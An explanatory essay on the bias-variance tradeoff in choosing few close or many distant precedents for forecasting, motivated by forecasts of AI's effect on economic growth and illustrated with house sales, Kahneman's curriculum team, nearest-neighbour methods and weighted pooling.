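# Few close precedents or many distant ones: the bias–variance tradeoff in forecasting AI

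## The choice between one close precedent and many distant ones

Forecasters who reason from past cases can rely on one or two that closely resemble the new situation, or average over many that resemble it only loosely. Statisticians describe this choice as a bias–variance tradeoff. An estimate from one or two close cases has little bias, but its variance is high because chance strongly affects how any one case turns out. Averaging over many cases removes most of the effect of chance, but the result may be biased because those cases differ from the new situation.

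Forecasts of advanced AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect predictions of annual growth in rich countries that range from 10–15 percent to 30 percent or more, while their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5 percent. Growth today is about 2 percent. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about how the effects of automation spread through an economy, but the choice of historical comparison alone can also produce a wide spread. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models a modest growth effect if AI follows the pattern of earlier information and communication technologies, and a transformative one if it follows the pattern of past industrial revolutions.

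The Industrial Revolution is the tempting choice for a single precedent. Most economies grew at a similarly slow rate for centuries, as the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) recounts, and then the industrialising countries pulled away. Anyone who suspects that AI could cause a change on that scale has very few other precedents, and a list of ordinary inventions seems irrelevant by comparison. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the Industrial Revolution as their comparison when they ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold.

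The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so a forecaster cannot tell how much of its pace was accidental. A forecast based on it includes whatever was. The forecaster also has to choose how to apply the outcome to the present. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, argues that the same acceleration suggests a tenfold rise in the growth rate if measured as a multiple of the earlier rate, but growth of only about 2.8 percent a year if measured against normal year-to-year swings.

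A forecaster can instead average over many distant precedents. *AI and the Economy* (2026) places AI among the general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that spread across industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Its examples are the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet. A forecaster can extend the list with lesser technologies such as broadband, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). With dozens of technologies in the pool, the peculiarities of any one have little effect on the average. But AI may differ from all of them in the same respect, for example if it can do the work of inventing. The average would then be off by the full effect of that difference, and adding more technologies would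 make the forecaster more confident without reducing the error.

### One sale next door or fifty across the city

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what a particular house will sell for. The house is the *target case*, the new case whose outcome the forecaster wants to know. Each earlier sale is a potential *precedent*, a past case with a known outcome that the forecaster uses to predict the outcome of the target case. The *reference class* is the set of precedents whose outcomes the forecaster pools, and it can have fifty members or only one.

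A house's sale price depends on luck as well as on the house's qualities. Two keen bidders might turn up on the same afternoon, or the seller might have to move by Friday. Each house therefore has an expected price, which averages over this luck, and an actual price somewhere around it. Suppose the target house has an expected price of £400,000, and luck typically moves any sale by £40,000 in either direction. A near-identical house next door has a slightly better garden and an expected price of £404,000. The £4,000 is the neighbouring house's *offset*, the difference between a precedent's expected outcome and the target case's expected outcome.

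The neighbour's house sold last month. If that sale could be repeated many times, the average price would be a good guide, off by only £4,000. But the forecaster has only one sale, and it may well have gone through at £365,000 or £445,000.

If we instead average fifty sales from across the city, good and bad luck largely cancel, and the typical scatter falls from £40,000 to under £6,000. The offsets of the fifty houses also cancel to the extent that some are positive and others negative. Averaging cannot remove a *shared offset*, one that all members of the class have in the same direction. If the target house has two bedrooms and all fifty of the others have three or more, the average will be too high, perhaps by £30,000, and it would still be too high with five thousand such sales.

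In statistics, *bias* is the average error of a forecasting method over many repetitions, whatever the cause. It is £4,000 for the sale next door and £30,000 for the fifty. (Psychologists also use the word for wishful thinking and other slants of judgment.) *Variance* measures how much a method's forecasts scatter around their own average because outcomes are partly chance. It is large for the single sale and small for the fifty.

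Choosing between the two methods requires a single score, usually the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared forecast errors. Squaring makes one big miss count for more than several small ones. The score equals the squared bias, plus the variance, plus the target's unpredictable variation, which no choice of precedents can reduce. Here that variation is the luck in the sale still to come.

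With these invented figures, the root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss, is about £57,000 for the sale next door and about £50,000 for the fifty sales. The crude city average is more accurate, even though its bias is more than seven times as large. If the shared offset doubles to £60,000, however, the typical miss from the fifty sales rises to about £72,000, and the house next door becomes the better guide. The two are about equally accurate when the shared offset is roughly £40,000. Choosing between them therefore requires some knowledge of the size of the offset, which the average of the fifty prices does not provide.

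A forecaster can also use a number of precedents between one and fifty. A *nearest-neighbour forecast* averages the outcomes of the k precedents most similar to the target case, where the forecaster chooses k. *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Hedonic Methods for Real Estate Price Prediction* (2021), which builds price models for Boulder, Colorado, compares the method to how estate agents and appraisers already work. They find homes of similar size, type and location, and value the new one near their average price. The statistical literature treats the choice of k as a tradeoff between bias and variance, as *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) sets out.

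Property valuers usually rely on a small number of comparable sales. Max Kummerow (2007), in *Price Differences Models*, gives three as an example of normal practice and thinks this is reasonable because a larger sample includes more varied properties, locations and buyers, which can make the estimate worse. His undated paper *Error Trade-offs in Selection of Comparable Sales for Residential Valuations* calls the problem a dilemma of "sample heterogeneity versus sample size" and says that seventy years of academic work on statistical valuation had not escaped it.

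Valuers also adjust for differences, which the example above left out. If a valuer knows that the better garden is worth £4,000, subtracting £4,000 removes the offset. An offset causes error only to the extent that the forecaster doesn't know its size. Even so, Kummerow and Galfalvy (2002), in *Error Trade-offs in Regression Appraisal Methods*, conclude that the right number of sales varies from one data set to the next. Property valuation has plenty of finished sales that anyone can use to check a method.

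### The curriculum team

The advice to forecast from similar past cases owes much to an episode in Israel in the 1970s. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes assembling a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. The team included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. Every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years.

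He then asked Fox how long other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, replied that about 40 percent of them had never finished, and that all the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years. When asked how the present team compared, he rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway. The book took eight more years, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

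Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking. In the *inside view*, you forecast from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the chapters still to write and the progress so far. In the *outside view*, you forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases.

The story is weaker evidence for the outside view than its fame suggests, as Kahneman readily admits. He calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen class gives a ballpark estimate. Fox was relying on his memory of a limited number of teams, but the gap between two years and seven was so wide that even a small class with sizeable offsets could expose the error. The team didn't need to decide whether to compare itself with curriculum projects in general or only with those by similar teams in similar countries, because almost any choice would have shown that two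 years was too short.

The team's hopeful estimate also rested on a precedent of sorts, the chapters it had already written. A closer precedent is hard to think of, since the authors, book and ministry were all the same. Yet Kahneman notes that the early chapters were easier than the later ones and that the team's commitment was probably at its peak when it wrote them. So a precedent can resemble the target case in every visible way and still have a large offset.

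### A method without a rule for choosing the class

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) turned the lesson into a five-step procedure in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. The expert picks a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in that class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average, by more when outcomes are less predictable. Kahneman and Tversky still called the two approaches "internal" and "external" in this report.

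In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books in its category average 4,000. He believes he could predict which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a score of 0.6, on a scale where random guessing is 0 and perfect prediction is 1. The corrected forecast is the category average plus 0.6 of the 8,000-copy gap between that average and the publisher's estimate, or 8,800 copies.

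They give a definite rule for how far to trust the class average but no comparable rule for choosing the class, and the result depends on that choice. If the publisher had used the author's own previous books, and those had averaged 10,000 copies, the same arithmetic with the same score would have given 11,200.

Kahneman and Tversky write that choosing a reference class often involves "a trade-off between conflicting criteria". In their example, a forecaster could compare a new book with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or hardcover novels generally. The widest class may give the best estimate of the distribution but be too mixed to compare with the new book. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales may fall outside the range of the author's earlier sales. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic could be the most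 appropriate class here. That seems sensible, but they don't say how few or how dissimilar those books could be before another class became the better choice. They also acknowledge that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures.

They suggest making distant cases easier to compare by changing the quantity one forecasts. Development projects in different technologies have wildly different costs, but the percentages by which they overrun their budgets are easier to compare. A good choice of units shrinks the offsets across the whole class, so forecasters can use more precedents. But a change of units can also change the answer, as it does in Clancy's two readings of the Industrial Revolution. They regard some problems as essentially unique, with little or no useful record of similar outcomes, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective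 cure for leukaemia. One could reasonably add AI's effect on growth to that list.

Later advice has mostly restated the difficulty. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, developed the outside view into *reference class forecasting*, which the British government decided in 2004 to use in appraising large transport projects. He writes that the class must be "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be ...". A planner with data on old railway projects still has to decide which ones are similar enough to include. Flyvbjerg also grants that the method may miss outcomes without historical precedent, and that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Greenberg (2015), explaining the method to general readers, describes the tradeoff between more cases and more similar cases and says that the best balance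 isn't clear.

In *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, the interviewer Joseph Walker pointed out to Kahneman that the ideal reference class for a personal forecast would contain people identical to oneself, which leaves a sample size of one. Kahneman replied that there is no single answer. He advised trying several classes, and thought Flyvbjerg would say the same. If the classes roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". Different reference classes for AI and growth give forecasts that don't agree.

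Others had noticed this tension long before Kahneman's team met, including the logician John Venn in the nineteenth century and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth. Evidence on how to handle it now comes from the mathematics of forecast error, philosophical argument, tests on past data and the record of AI forecasts.

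## How the error of a forecast depends on its precedents

With the invented house prices, the fifty sales across the city gave a more accurate forecast than the sale next door when their shared offset was £30,000, but a less accurate one when it was £60,000. Algebra shows at what offset this changes, and why collecting more sales can't always change that offset.

We write μ for the target case's expected outcome. A precedent's outcome is μ plus its offset plus noise, the part that comes from chance. Noise is zero on average and has variance s², so its typical size is s, the standard deviation. The target's outcome is μ plus its own noise. For now, we assume that s² is the same for every case and that the noise in each case is independent of the noise in the others.

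A forecaster who averages k precedents predicts μ plus their mean offset plus their mean noise. The forecast therefore misses the target's outcome by

mean offset + mean noise − target's noise.

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because each contains a noise term that is zero on average and independent of whatever multiplies it. The mean of k independent noise terms has variance s²/k. This leaves

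mean squared error = (mean offset)² + s²/k + s².

Unless noted, the comparisons below leave out the last s², the chance variation in the target's own outcome, and include only squared bias plus variance. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) derives the same split for any method that learns from examples, and describes the tension between the two terms as a kind of "uncertainty principle".

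### When no number of distant cases is enough

Let one close precedent have offset b, and let n distant precedents share the offset B. The close case has an error of b² + s² and the distant group has an error of B² + s²/n. The distant group is more accurate only if

B² − b² < s²(1 − 1/n).

The left side is the extra squared bias from using distant cases, and the right side is the variance saved by averaging them. As n grows, the right side rises towards s² but never reaches it, so if B² − b² is s² or more, no number of distant cases will be more accurate than the close precedent. If the close precedent is a perfect match, with b = 0, distant cases can do better only if their shared offset is smaller than s. This is why the two ways of pricing the house were equally accurate at a shared offset of about £40,000, which was also the figure for luck in a single sale.

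In another invented example, a forecaster wants to know how long a new technology will take to reach half of all households. Chance typically moves such times by 10 years, so s² is 100. One close precedent with an offset of 2 years has an error of 4 + 100 = 104. Twenty distant precedents that share an offset of 8 years have an error of 64 + 5 = 69, so they are the better guide. If they share an offset of 12 years, their error is 144 + 5 = 149, and the close precedent is better.

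With the 8-year offset, the forecaster didn't need all twenty cases, since three distant ones would already have brought the error down to 97. With the 12-year offset, even two thousand cases would leave the error just above 144. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few cases. Going from one case to two removes half of the variance in a single case, while going from ten to twenty removes another 5 percent of it. A forecaster who already has ten distant precedents should probably check whether they share an offset instead of looking for ten more.

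The choice of precedents matters less once the error includes chance variation in the target's own outcome. Adding 100 to each squared error for this variation and taking the square root gives a typical miss of about 14.3 years for the close precedent, 13.0 years for the distant group with the smaller offset and 15.8 years for the distant group with the larger one. Even the best choice of precedents leaves a large error when outcomes depend this much on chance.

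### Offsets that cancel and offsets that don't

In these examples, all the distant technologies differ from the target in the same direction and by the same amount. If their offsets instead scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 12 years, some technologies would spread much faster than the target should and others much more slowly. Each outcome would then differ from μ for two unrelated reasons, with variances of 144 and 100, and the average of twenty would have an error of (144 + 100)/20, or 12.2.

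A typical member of this group differs from the target about as much as each member of the group whose error was 149, but the scattered group is far more accurate than the close precedent or the group with a shared offset of 8. Dissimilarity harms a forecast mainly when the precedents differ from the target in the same direction. In general, if the offsets have mean B and scatter t, the error is B² + (t² + s²)/n, and a larger group shrinks everything except B².

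A forecaster can see how widely a group's outcomes scatter, but not the offset they share. The outcomes in the scattered group have a standard deviation of about 15.6 years, compared with only 10 years in the group with a shared offset of 12 years. The second group's standard error, the usual measure of how uncertain an average is, would be about 2.2 years, although its average is off by 12. Someone who judged the two groups by how well their members agreed would therefore choose the worse one.

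Offsets cancel only if they differ among the members of the class. Uncertainty about the direction of a shared offset is easy to confuse with such differences, but it doesn't cancel the offset. Suppose a forecaster thinks the twenty technologies are either all 12 years too slow or all 12 years too fast, and considers the two equally likely. The offset averaged over the two possibilities is zero, but the squared error is 149 in either case.

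The same distinction appears in research on transfer learning, where a program learns from one body of data and makes predictions about another. Tian (2024) presents an upper limit on the error of a prediction rule fitted without data from the target setting. One term in the limit shrinks as the data from the other setting grow, while two others stay the same. These are "posterior drift", which measures how much outcomes differ between the two settings when the features are the same, and "covariate shift", which measures how much the mix of features differs. Both act as a shared offset.

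### Precedents that share their luck

The variance is s²/k if luck in one case is independent of luck in another, but in historical cases it often isn't. Electricity, the telephone and the car all spread through American homes in overlapping decades, and the boom of the 1920s and the depression of the 1930s affected all three. Any luck that came from the boom was therefore shared, and averaging the three cases would not remove it.

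Statisticians measure such a connection by the correlation ρ, which is 0 when the noise in two cases is unrelated and 1 when it is identical. If every pair of precedents has the same correlation, the variance of their average is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The ρs² part of the variance doesn't shrink as n grows. If the noise in the twenty technologies with a shared offset of 8 years has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average rises from 5 to 33.5 and its total error from 69 to 97.5. That is still slightly below the close precedent's 104, but a correlation of 0.4 would push it above. The break-even condition becomes B² − b² < s²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n), so a correlation of 0.3 lowers the ceiling on B² − b² for large n from 100 to 70.

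One can express the loss as an effective number of precedents, the number of independent cases that would give the same variance. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is about three for n = 20 cases with a correlation of ρ = 0.3. Adding more cases barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. A hundred such technologies would provide only slightly more independent evidence than three unrelated cases.

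Shared luck isn't always a fault in a set of precedents. If the target will go through the same boom, the forecast should include the boom's effect. If the target's noise also has a correlation of 0.3 with the noise of each technology, the total squared error, which here includes the target's own luck, falls from 197.5 to 137.5 because the forecast and the outcome tend to move together. This is one good reason for a property valuer to prefer last month's sales to those of ten years ago, apart from any difference between the houses.

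### One precedent measured many times

Forecasters who are attached to a single precedent may try to compensate by studying it in great depth. A historian of the Industrial Revolution can examine a century of annual output, dozens of industries and every county in Britain, but all these data come from one precedent and are easily mistaken for a large sample.

Measuring the same precedent repeatedly reduces only the measurement error. For the close technology with an offset of 2 years, suppose that historians can measure how long it took to spread only with a typical error of 5 years. With one measurement, the forecast's squared error is 4 + 100 + 25 = 129. With a hundred independent measurements it falls to 104.25, but it can never go below 104, because all the measurements concern the same event, with the same luck in it. The historians would have a very precise figure for something that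 could easily have come out ten years earlier or later.

Parts of one event can count as partly separate precedents if chance affects them separately. British counties industrialised under the same government, currency and patent system, and went through the same wars with France, so their outcomes were linked. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, a hundred counties have an effective number of about 1.1 independent precedents.

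Detailed study can also show how the precedent differs from the target, and the forecaster can then adjust for the difference, as a valuer does for a better garden. This helps little with a close precedent, because even a perfect adjustment would remove only the 4 that comes from the offset and leave the 100 that comes from luck. It helps much more with the distant group, where removing a shared offset of 8 years would cut the error from 69 to 5.

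A single precedent also provides no estimate of its own noise. Its outcome is the sum of μ, an offset and some luck, and we can't tell from the total how large each part is. The standard formula for estimating variance divides the sum of squared deviations from the average by k − 1, which for one case gives zero divided by zero. With two precedents and normally distributed noise, a 95 percent confidence interval for s still runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With twenty, it runs from about 0.76 to 1.46 times.

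So a forecaster who relies on one close case has to estimate s from other cases, which in practice are more distant. Even deciding to ignore a broad class requires some information from it, since the break-even condition contains s². The estimate may also be wrong. If the distant cases have scattered offsets, the spread of their outcomes combines that scatter with noise. In the example above, the spread is 15.6 years when the true s is 10, so the forecaster would think the close precedent less reliable than it is.

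B is harder to estimate. Subtracting the close precedent's outcome from the average of the distant group gives an estimate of B − b, but it includes all the luck in the close case. In the example, this estimate would typically be wrong by about 10 years, while the choice between the methods depends on whether B is 8 or 12 years.

### Adding neighbours one at a time

A forecaster can also start from the closest precedent and keep adding the next closest. Biau and Devroye (2015), in *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method*, think that searching old data for the closest match is a sensible if primitive idea that mathematics can make rigorous. A nearest-neighbour forecast extends this idea to the k closest matches. As k rises, the variance falls as s²/k, while the mean offset usually grows because each added precedent is less similar than the last.

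The table below shows this process for twenty precedents. The closest has an offset of 1 year, the next 2 years, and so on, all in the same direction. The noise again has a standard deviation of 10 years.

| Precedents averaged (k) | Squared mean offset | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 101.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 50.00 | 52.25 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 33.33 | 37.33 |
| 5 | 9.00 | 20.00 | 29.00 |
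| 6 | 12.25 | 16.67 | 28.92 |
| 10 | 30.25 | 10.00 | 40.25 |
| 20 | 110.25 | 5.00 | 115.25 |

Five or six precedents are best, and anything from four to eight is nearly as good. Using all twenty is worse than using only the closest one. A forecaster who uses all twenty ignores similarity and would give the same answer for any target, as Geman and colleagues note.

They also ran the process on artificial data, where they knew the truth and could measure bias and variance separately. Each example was a point in a rectangle, and the task was to predict whether it belonged to the class above or below a wavy line. They drew a hundred training sets of a hundred examples each. When a point's position determined its class, using two or three neighbours gave the smallest error. In another version, they moved each point a random distance before assigning its class, so chance decided many of the cases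 near the line, and the best number of neighbours rose to eight or nine.

Even when there was no noise in the outcomes, using one neighbour wasn't best, because chance still decided which examples lay near the target, and so how misleading the closest one was. Chance also affects which historical precedents forecasters have to draw on.

The case for trusting a single close match is better than the table suggests. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, given an unlimited supply of past cases, copying the outcome of the nearest one has at most twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. If a type of project fails 90 percent of the time, the best forecast is to predict failure every time, which is wrong 10 percent of the time. A forecaster who copies one perfectly matched precedent is wrong whenever one of the two projects fails and the other succeeds, which happens 18 percent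 of the time.

For numerical forecasts, the factor of two follows from the decomposition. A single precedent with no offset gives a squared error of s² + s², one term for the precedent's luck and one for the target's, while a forecaster who knew μ would have a squared error of s². In the example in years, these correspond to typical misses of 14.1 and 10 years. Someone with a no-offset precedent could therefore reduce the typical miss by at most about 30 percent, however many other cases they found. But the theorem relies on an unlimited supply of cases to guarantee that the nearest one has no offset, and forecasters have only a limited supply of events like the industrial revolution.

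Charles Stone showed in 1977 that averaging can remove the extra error too. *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* (1994) summarises the conditions, which are that k grows without limit while k/n, the share of the n available cases that the forecaster uses, shrinks to zero. The noise averages out as k grows, and the neighbours' offsets disappear because the shrinking share makes the neighbours more and more similar to the target. The result holds for practically any relation between the features of a case and its outcome.

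The theorem gives very little help in choosing k for an actual set of precedents. The square root of n and its natural logarithm both satisfy the two conditions, but the first gives ten neighbours for a hundred cases and a thousand for a million, while the second gives about five and about fourteen. Geman and colleagues make the same complaint about such theorems, which describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit.

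A more specific answer requires an assumption about how quickly outcomes change as cases become less similar. Györfi (2013), in *Nonparametric Statistics*, warns that without one, the improvement from extra data can be arbitrarily slow. He assumes that the expected outcome changes by at most C for each unit of distance between two cases, and he describes every case by d numerical features, with d at least three. The error of a nearest-neighbour forecast, averaged over targets, is then no more than

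s²/k + constant × C² × (k/n)^(2/d).

The last term is the upper limit on squared bias. To find k neighbours among n cases, the forecaster has to search a region that contains a fraction k/n of the cases. In d dimensions, the width of that region is proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). Multiplying the width by C gives the largest bias to expect, and squaring the result gives the last term.

The number of neighbours k that minimises the total error grows in proportion to n^(2/(d+2)), where n is the number of past cases and d is the number of features. The best k is larger when outcomes are noisier and smaller when they change steeply from one case to the next. If the number of cases grows a thousandfold, the best k grows about sixteenfold with three features, but only about fourfold with eight. A big archive of past cases is therefore useful mostly because it contains closer matches, and the forecaster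 should leave most of it out of the average.

### Why extra detail leaves every precedent farther away

The number of features matters so much because cases are rarely similar in many respects at once. If cases are spread evenly over the full range of every feature and only one feature counts, the closest tenth of them fall within a tenth of its range. With two features, the closest tenth covers about 32 percent of the range of each. With ten, it covers about 79 percent, so many of these cases are not really close.

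This problem is called the "curse of dimensionality", a name Geman and colleagues trace to the mathematician Richard Bellman. As a result, according to the teaching notes *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification*, the nearest neighbours may be relatively far away and can make a numerical forecast badly biased. In Györfi's bound, halving the error takes about six times as many cases when there are three features, 32 times as many when there are eight, and over a thousand times as many when there are eighteen.

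Some applications have enough data for their number of variables. Geman and colleagues contrast two examples. Lenders predicting whether applicants would repay loans had many thousands of records and about 20 variables for each applicant. Engineers at General Motors trying to reduce faulty castings had only 470 examples and 80 variables. The engineers still cut their scrap rate by over 75 percent, because they only needed to find one range of settings that worked. Predicting the result of an arbitrary combination of settings would have been risky with so few examples.

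People who forecast large social changes usually have fewer cases than the engineers and could easily list as many variables. When a reference class looks too crude, it is natural to require that cases match in more respects. Kahneman's curriculum team could have compared itself only with teams that had the same subject, the same sort of authors, a similar ministry and a similar budget. Together these requirements would probably have left no team to compare with, even though each sounds reasonable.

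Learning which differences matter can reduce the error. Geman and colleagues show this with handwritten digits, which a program had to identify by comparing them with 200 labelled examples. Each digit was a grid of 16 by 16 black or white squares. Counting the squares that differ between two digits is a crude measure of similarity, because a "7" shifted slightly to one side is still a 7 but differs in many squares. The researchers replaced this count with a measure of how much one shape has to bend to match another, which ignores shifts and increases only a little for small distortions. The same nearest-neighbour method, with the same examples, then made considerably fewer mistakes. It also did better than a neural network, whose best result had been almost identical to that of the square count.

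The better measure helped because it was based on a true assumption about handwriting. Forecasters make similar assumptions when they decide that a technology's cost affects how fast it spreads and its colour doesn't. A wrong assumption would lead them to use precedents that seem close but aren't.

### Targets beyond the edge of the record

Suppose that cost overruns grow with project size, and that a forecast averages the overruns of the past projects closest in size to the target. If some of these projects are larger than the target and others are smaller, the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the target is larger than any past project, the average will be too low. Including more projects lowers it further, because each one added is smaller still.

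In Geman and colleagues' wavy-line task, the target sometimes lies far to the left or right of all the examples. With few neighbours and few examples, the forecast then depends heavily on which examples happened to fall near the edge. With more of both, the forecast becomes stable but is still wrong, because the predicted boundary between the classes settles into a flat line while the true one keeps rising and falling. They suggest building in the expectation that the pattern repeats. That would fix this task, but the forecaster has to get the expectation from something other than the nearby examples.

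Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing k, is also less reliable when the target lies outside the range of past cases. The forecaster leaves out one past case, forecasts it from the others and records the squared error. After repeating this for every case, the forecaster keeps the k with the smallest total error. According to Geman and colleagues, the results are often strikingly good. But the procedure needs a reasonable number of finished cases, and it only measures how well those cases predict one another. It can't detect that the target differs from all of them in the same direction.

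Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, come close to supplying the rule for choosing a reference class that Kahneman and Tversky left out. They consider several sources of data, each with an estimate of how far it differs from the target, and prove an upper limit on the expected loss from using every source within a given distance. A forecaster can choose the distance that minimises this limit, which in effect means adding sources, closest first, until the next would add more error through dissimilarity than it removes by reducing noise. But Crammer and colleagues take the estimates of dissimilarity as given, and for a target outside the range of past cases, these are the hardest thing to obtain.

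### Whether very large models escape the tradeoff

Later results in machine learning seem to contradict the classical picture. Geman and colleagues concluded in 1992 that the neural networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, partly because a flexible model needs impossibly many examples to keep its variance down. Much larger networks went on to solve many of those problems. Researchers also found that a network's error on new cases can rise as the network grows, then fall again once it is big enough to fit its training data perfectly, a pattern called double descent. In the 1992 experiments, variance dipped in the largest network, which may have been an early sign of this pattern, though Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to complications in the training.

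Double descent undermines the expectation that a more flexible model must have a higher variance. It doesn't affect the decomposition of squared error, which is algebra, and it matters little for a forecast from a handful of precedents. An average of three outcomes has no parameters to add, and its variance is s²/3 if their noise is independent. A very large model might improve such a forecast if it had learned from many other cases which differences matter, because the forecaster could then adjust for the offsets. The improvement would depend on whether what the model learned from those cases applies to the target.

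## Combining close and distant precedents by weighting

In the example with offsets of 1 to 20 years, the best nearest-neighbour forecast weighted the six closest precedents equally and excluded the rest. A forecaster can instead reduce the weights gradually as the precedents become less similar.

If the weights add up to 1, the forecast's bias is the weighted average of the offsets, and its variance is s² times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the forecaster uses the eight closest precedents, with weights in the proportions 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. The squared bias is 11.1 and the variance 15.7, for a total error of 26.9. The best equal-weight average had an error of 28.9, so someone who already knows the right cut-off gains little from gradual weights. They help more when the forecaster has included too many cases. Averaging all twenty equally gave an error of 115, while weights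 that fall steadily from 20 to 1 reduce it to 60. Researchers have used similarity weights to forecast new films' earnings.

The forecaster still has to decide how fast the weights should fall, which is much the same problem as choosing k. The weights should also reflect how much luck affects each source.

### Weighting each source by its error

Suppose that the close technology in the earlier example took 30 years to reach half of all households, and that the twenty distant ones took 15 years on average. The close precedent had an offset of 2 years and a squared error of 104, and the distant group had a shared offset of 8 years and a squared error of 69. The forecaster now knows only the typical sizes of these offsets. Each is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other, so 104 and 69 are the error variances of the two sources.

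If the close precedent has weight w and the distant group has the rest, the error variance of the combined forecast is

w² × 104 + (1 − w)² × 69.

The combined forecast's error variance is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to one divided by its error variance, which is called *inverse-variance weighting*. The close precedent then has a weight of 69/173, or about 0.40, and the distant group about 0.60. The forecast is about 21 years, and its error variance is about 41, well below that of either source alone. Even the noisier source improves the forecast, because its errors are unrelated to the other source's and partly cancel them. When the error also includes random variation in the target itself, the typical miss is 11.9 years, compared with 13.0 for the distant group and 14.3 for the close precedent.

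The squared error of 41 is an average over the possible directions of the offsets. The error is 49 if both offsets go in the same direction and 34 if they go in opposite directions. A forecaster who has reason to expect the same direction, perhaps because the new technology is cheaper than all its precedents, should adjust for that before combining the precedents.

Medical researchers combine trials in the same way. Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, describe an analysis of teriflunomide, a drug for multiple sclerosis. In two adult trials, patients on the drug had first relapses at 0.72 and 0.63 times the rate of patients on placebo. Inverse-variance weighting of the logarithms of these ratios gives a combined ratio of about 0.68. The standard error on the logarithmic scale falls from about 0.11 or 0.12 for each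 trial to 0.08 for the two together. This calculation makes no allowance for offsets, so it is appropriate for estimating a single effect that both trials share, but it would overstate how much can be learned from them about a different population, such as children.

The answer in the technology example depends largely on the allowance for offsets. The table below shows the best weights for different typical sizes of the distant group's shared offset.

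| Assumed size of shared offset (years) | Weight on distant group | Forecast (years) | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 16.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 17.5 | 17 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 21.0 | 41 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 23.8 | 61 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 26.9 | 83 |

Every row uses the same precedents and outcomes, but the forecast ranges from 16 to 27 years. The error variance in each row is correct only if the assumed size is correct.

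A moderate mistake about the size of the distant group's bias does limited harm. Suppose the forecaster assumes a bias of 8 years and gives the close precedent a weight of 0.40 and the distant group 0.60. If the bias is actually 12 years, the error variance is 70, compared with 61 under the best weights. The combination remains better than the close precedent alone until the bias reaches about 15 years. At 20 years, the error variance is 163, and the forecaster would have done much better to ignore the distant group.

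### Pulling groups towards their common average

With several groups of precedents, a forecaster can estimate the typical offset instead of assuming it. Past technologies might fall into groups such as kitchen appliances, vehicles and communication devices. In a *hierarchical model*, each group has its own expected outcome, which varies around an overall mean with a standard deviation usually written τ. Individual cases vary around their group's expected outcome. If the group averages differ by more than chance variation within groups would produce, the forecaster can estimate τ from the excess.

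The estimate for each group is a compromise between its own average and the overall mean. If the overall mean is well known, the group's own average has a weight of

τ² / (τ² + s²/n),

where n is the number of cases in the group. With τ at 8 years and s at 10, a group with one case has a weight of 39 percent on its own result, and a group with ten cases has 86 percent. This is *partial pooling*. Statisticians also call it *shrinkage*, because each estimate moves towards the overall mean. Röver and Friede (2018), in *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation*, explain how the amount of shrinkage depends on the apparent differences between groups. If τ is zero, all the groups share one estimate, and if it is very large, each keeps its own. Kahneman and Tversky's correction of the publisher's sales forecast has the same form, with the category average as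 the overall mean.

If the target belongs to a group with no finished cases, the forecast is the overall mean, and its uncertainty includes all of the between-group variance, τ². Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, describes this as predicting an additional draw from the population of studies. Collecting more groups makes the overall mean more certain, but the error variance of the forecast can't fall below τ².

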